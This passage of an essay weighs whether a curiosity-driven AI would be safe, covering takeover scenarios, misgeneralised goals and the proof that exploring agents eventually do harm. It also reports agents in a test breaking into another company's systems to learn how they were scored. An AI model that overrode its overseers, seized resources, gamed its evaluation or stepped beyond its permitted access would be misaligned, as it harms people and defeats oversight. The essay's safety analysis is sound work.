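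An agent could lose interest in people without attacking them. In an interview with BCG, Schmidhuber points out that we don't set out to kill ants just because we are smarter, and says that all the world's ants still weigh about as much as all its people. This is only partly reassuring, because people building a house don't first check the site for ants. An agent that wanted to learn about everything could use almost any material and energy it could get. Alexander imagines it taking the Earth apart to build a very large particle accelerator. Schmidhuber expects AIs to be more interested in spreading through space than in the Earth, but that would protect us only if they didn't also want the Earth's resources.

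### Whether a simulation would do

An AI may have more efficient ways to study human society than leaving it intact. Alexander suggests that it might dissect a few thousand people to learn the basic principles, then run simulations. The simulated people could be crude, like the citizens in the computer game SimCity, who are little more than preferences about traffic. The AI also wouldn't care if they were detailed enough to be conscious.

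The best reply here is that destroying a source of novelty is wasteful. A simulation can only show what follows from its assumptions, and an agent that doesn't yet understand people can't know which details it may safely leave out. Simulating eight billion people accurately might also take far more resources than leaving the real ones alone, since real people feed themselves and the agent doesn't have to compute their thoughts.

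This reply holds for an agent that still knows little about us, but it weakens as the agent learns. The agent can understand how traffic jams form without knowing what each driver had for breakfast. It could also scan everybody before destroying them, as Alexander predicts, and so keep much of the information that Musk says it would lose.

Musk compares humanity with rocks and identical robots, but the agent would compare it with the most interesting thing it could make from the same resources. Patel asked whether an AI might prefer what it could turn us into, and pointed out that it could make a million different kinds of robot. Mowshowitz also asks why an AI that found identical robots dull wouldn't make varied ones. If leaving us alone is worth 10 units to the agent and the best alternative is worth 11, it will choose the alternative, even if it already gets a trillion units elsewhere.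 So even if the agent would give up almost nothing by sparing us, we aren't safe if it also pursues very small gains.

Musk's point about variety helps somewhat. An agent that already had a trillion varied machines might gain little from another, while humanity would remain the only thing of its kind. Whether that would be enough depends on what else a superintelligence could make, which nobody knows. But people would have to be more interesting than all of the many alternatives, including altered humans.

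### Learning the wrong curiosity

Even if the right kind of curiosity were safe, Alexander doubts that anyone could reliably produce it. Suppose a company rewards an AI whenever it seems curious, and the AI finds lost Mayan cities and sends probes to Neptune's moons. Many goals could produce this behaviour, and some of them would become dangerous only once the AI was powerful.

- It might want to know the position and nature of every atom in the solar system. It could achieve this by emptying the solar system, since then there would be nothing left to know.
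- It might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate matters.
- It might be attracted to complexity by a definition that ranks random noise above people, and replace us with noise.

The designer can answer some of this with a better formula. An agent rewarded for learning progress or information gain would gain little from random noise. It would also gain little from an empty solar system, because its reward would depend on how much it learned, not on how little remained unknown. The difference matters for Musk's slogan, because "understand the universe" could describe either goal. Mowshowitz points out that it is easiest to answer where humanity will go if humanity goes nowhere.

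Even an agent trained on a good formula might come to want something that only correlated with the reward during training, as with the AI that seemed so curious about Neptune. The designer also has to choose what counts as interesting, so giving the agent curiosity in place of morality doesn't avoid value judgements.

Musk answers that reality is the best test of an AI, because a rocket designed on false physics will blow up. Patel objected that an AI could be right about physics and still lie to people. A successful launch would show that the AI understood rockets, but not why it wanted to build one. Musk also wants tools that can trace a model's mistakes or deception to their origin inside the model. These tools would be valuable if they worked, but equally valuable for an AI with any other goal.

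Alexander accepts that every AI company faces this problem, but he thinks it is worse for a company that wants its AI to be curious. Developers can practise now on obedient AIs, which are useful for office work. They could also ask a slightly superhuman obedient AI to help make later ones safe, whereas a curious AI might prefer to study insects. Goals close to good curiosity can also be especially nasty, such as wanting to cut people open to see how they work.

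The point about practice is the weakest of these, because developers can also test curious agents in games and mathematics. But they would learn little from those tests about how an agent would treat people, because mazes and theorems can't suffer.

Musk also worries that programming morality could cause the "Waluigi effect", in which teaching an AI to be good also teaches it how to be the exact opposite. Alexander sees little evidence that this happens. If it did, he adds, it would affect curiosity too, producing a machine that preferred boring moon dust to interesting cities.

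### Exploring until something goes wrong

An agent can also cause harm without meaning to, because it doesn't know what will happen when it tries something. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proved that some agents will eventually do so.

The theorem is about "asymptotically optimal" agents, which eventually do about as well as possible from whatever situation they are in by then. This is a modest standard, since an agent stuck at the bottom of a well can meet it by doing as well as possible there. But the agent has to meet it in every world whose probabilities a computer program could calculate, because it can't rule any of them out in advance.

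The proof also assumes that the real world contains no "heaven", meaning the agent can't get nearly the maximum reward forever. Unlike a video game, the real world doesn't restart after a disaster.

Suppose the agent has pressed a red button nine times and gained nothing. In one possible world, everything so far has been exactly as in the real one, but the tenth press brings the maximum reward forever. The agent can't rule out that it is in that world, where never pressing the button again would mean doing worse than it could. So it has to press a tenth time. The same reasoning applies to the eleventh press and every later one, and to any other plan a computer could carry out, as long as the agent keeps finding itself in a situation where it could try it.

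Now suppose that each press has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent. Its chance of surviving n presses is at most

(1 − ε)ⁿ

which gets ever closer to zero. If ε is 1%, the chance is about 37% after 100 presses and 0.004% after 1,000. The agent may wait longer and longer between presses, but this only delays the end.

The agent can avoid destruction only if it loses every recognisable opportunity to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this being incapacitated, because an agent that can do much in the real world can also harm itself. They point out that a person can do so with just a pen. A slightly weaker version of the result applies to agents that have to be optimal only on average over time.

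The theorem applies to any event the agent could cause, not only its own destruction. If the agent keeps having opportunities to poison a reservoir, it will eventually do so. The theorem also applies to the agent that Cohen and colleagues designed in 2019, because that agent's curiosity fades but never disappears.

This doesn't prove that curiosity must be fatal. An agent can give up the guarantee of asymptotic optimality and stop exploring when success is unlikely. One of the researchers did something similar as a child, when he wondered whether he could fly by jumping from high enough but never tried it. In their paper's example, an agent has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other may start giving a reward of 1 at some unknown time, or may never give any. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action at the start is worth about 0.59 on average, compared with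 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and still gets nothing, another attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so it should stop.

An agent that pursues only interest has a reason to protect itself, since it can't learn anything after it has been destroyed. That is why Orseau and colleagues' knowledge-seeking agent avoids traps it knows about, though it can't avoid a trap it hasn't recognised. This reason for caution doesn't extend to people's safety. The agent wouldn't treat an experiment as a trap if it would kill everyone in a city but leave the agent unharmed.

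### Letting someone else explore

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is an agent called Mentee, which never chooses to explore by itself. When it expects to learn enough, it is likely to let a trusted mentor choose the next action. Otherwise, it takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. They prove that it will ask the mentor less and less often and eventually do at least as well as the mentor. *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a shorter online account, advises leaving all exploration to a person or some other trusted entity.

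Mentee was tested in a grid of 100 squares, some of which gave rewards and some of which were traps with a permanent penalty. The mentor knew where the traps were, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. It also did better than the mentor, though it let the mentor choose only about 7% of its actions.

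Mentee's exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and the rest of its behaviour may not be safe. It might wrongly conclude that an action was harmless and take it to get the reward. Cohen and colleagues considered having a person watch the agent and forbid dangerous actions instead. They think this is better if the person can recognise the danger, but in a complicated world she might avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it never occurred to her, and then fail to see the danger when the agent tried it.

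The remedy removes much of the reason for building an interest-driven agent. Mentee still seeks information, but it learns only from actions that somebody else thought of. It would suit a designer who wants an agent to become competent without taking wild risks, but not one who hopes it will discover things no person would think to look for.

### Limits on interest

A designer who wants the agent to explore on its own could limit the resources it uses to do so, for example by letting it use 1% of its computing time and electricity to investigate whatever it likes. This would keep most of the benefit when the agent has stopped learning and needs only an occasional new idea. It would also prevent the agent from turning the whole world into equipment for studying its favourite subject, provided that it couldn't raise the limit. The designer would also have to limit what the agent can affect,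 because an investigation that uses few resources can still have large effects. Releasing a virus to see how it spreads might take very little computing time or electricity, whereas a harmless calculation could take months.

A designer could restrict the agent's interest to certain tasks, such as proving theorems on a computer with no connection to anything else. AlphaGo found many new things within Go, so an agent in a rich enough subject might keep learning for a very long time. But it couldn't find connections to subjects outside its limits, and it would stagnate again if it ran out of new things to learn within them.

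A more serious difficulty is that the agent may learn more by crossing the boundary than by staying inside it. In August 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported on agents that broke into another company's systems during a test. It said the agents seemed to be looking for information about how the test was scored. They could have wanted that information because it was useful, not because they were curious.

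The designer could also rank interest below people's instructions. The agent would first rule out any option that people had forbidden or that would interfere with their orders, then choose the most interesting one left. Alexander's argument for obedience supports this arrangement. Musk could order an obedient AI to be maximally curious, then tell it to stop if it started cutting people open. If he made it maximally curious first, he might be unable to undo that choice.

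Musk's worry about imposing one person's values remains, because somebody has to give the orders. Alexander answers that many people could have AIs that follow different orders, which would keep power as widely spread as it is today. That would help only if no single AI became powerful enough to overrule the others. Ranking instructions first also doesn't solve the problem of training, because the agent has to learn obedience as reliably as the designer had hoped it would learn curiosity. An agent that learned obedience imperfectly might interpret an order to be careful in whatever way allowed the most interesting experiments.

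If the ranking worked, the agent could still pursue interest for its own sake, as someone with a demanding job can still love astronomy. How much it could do so would depend on its orders. If they dictated everything it did, it could never choose something because it was interesting, and would behave just like an agent that had no interests. To get variety or unexpected discoveries, people would have to leave it some time and some safe things to explore, and accept not knowing in advance what it would do with them.
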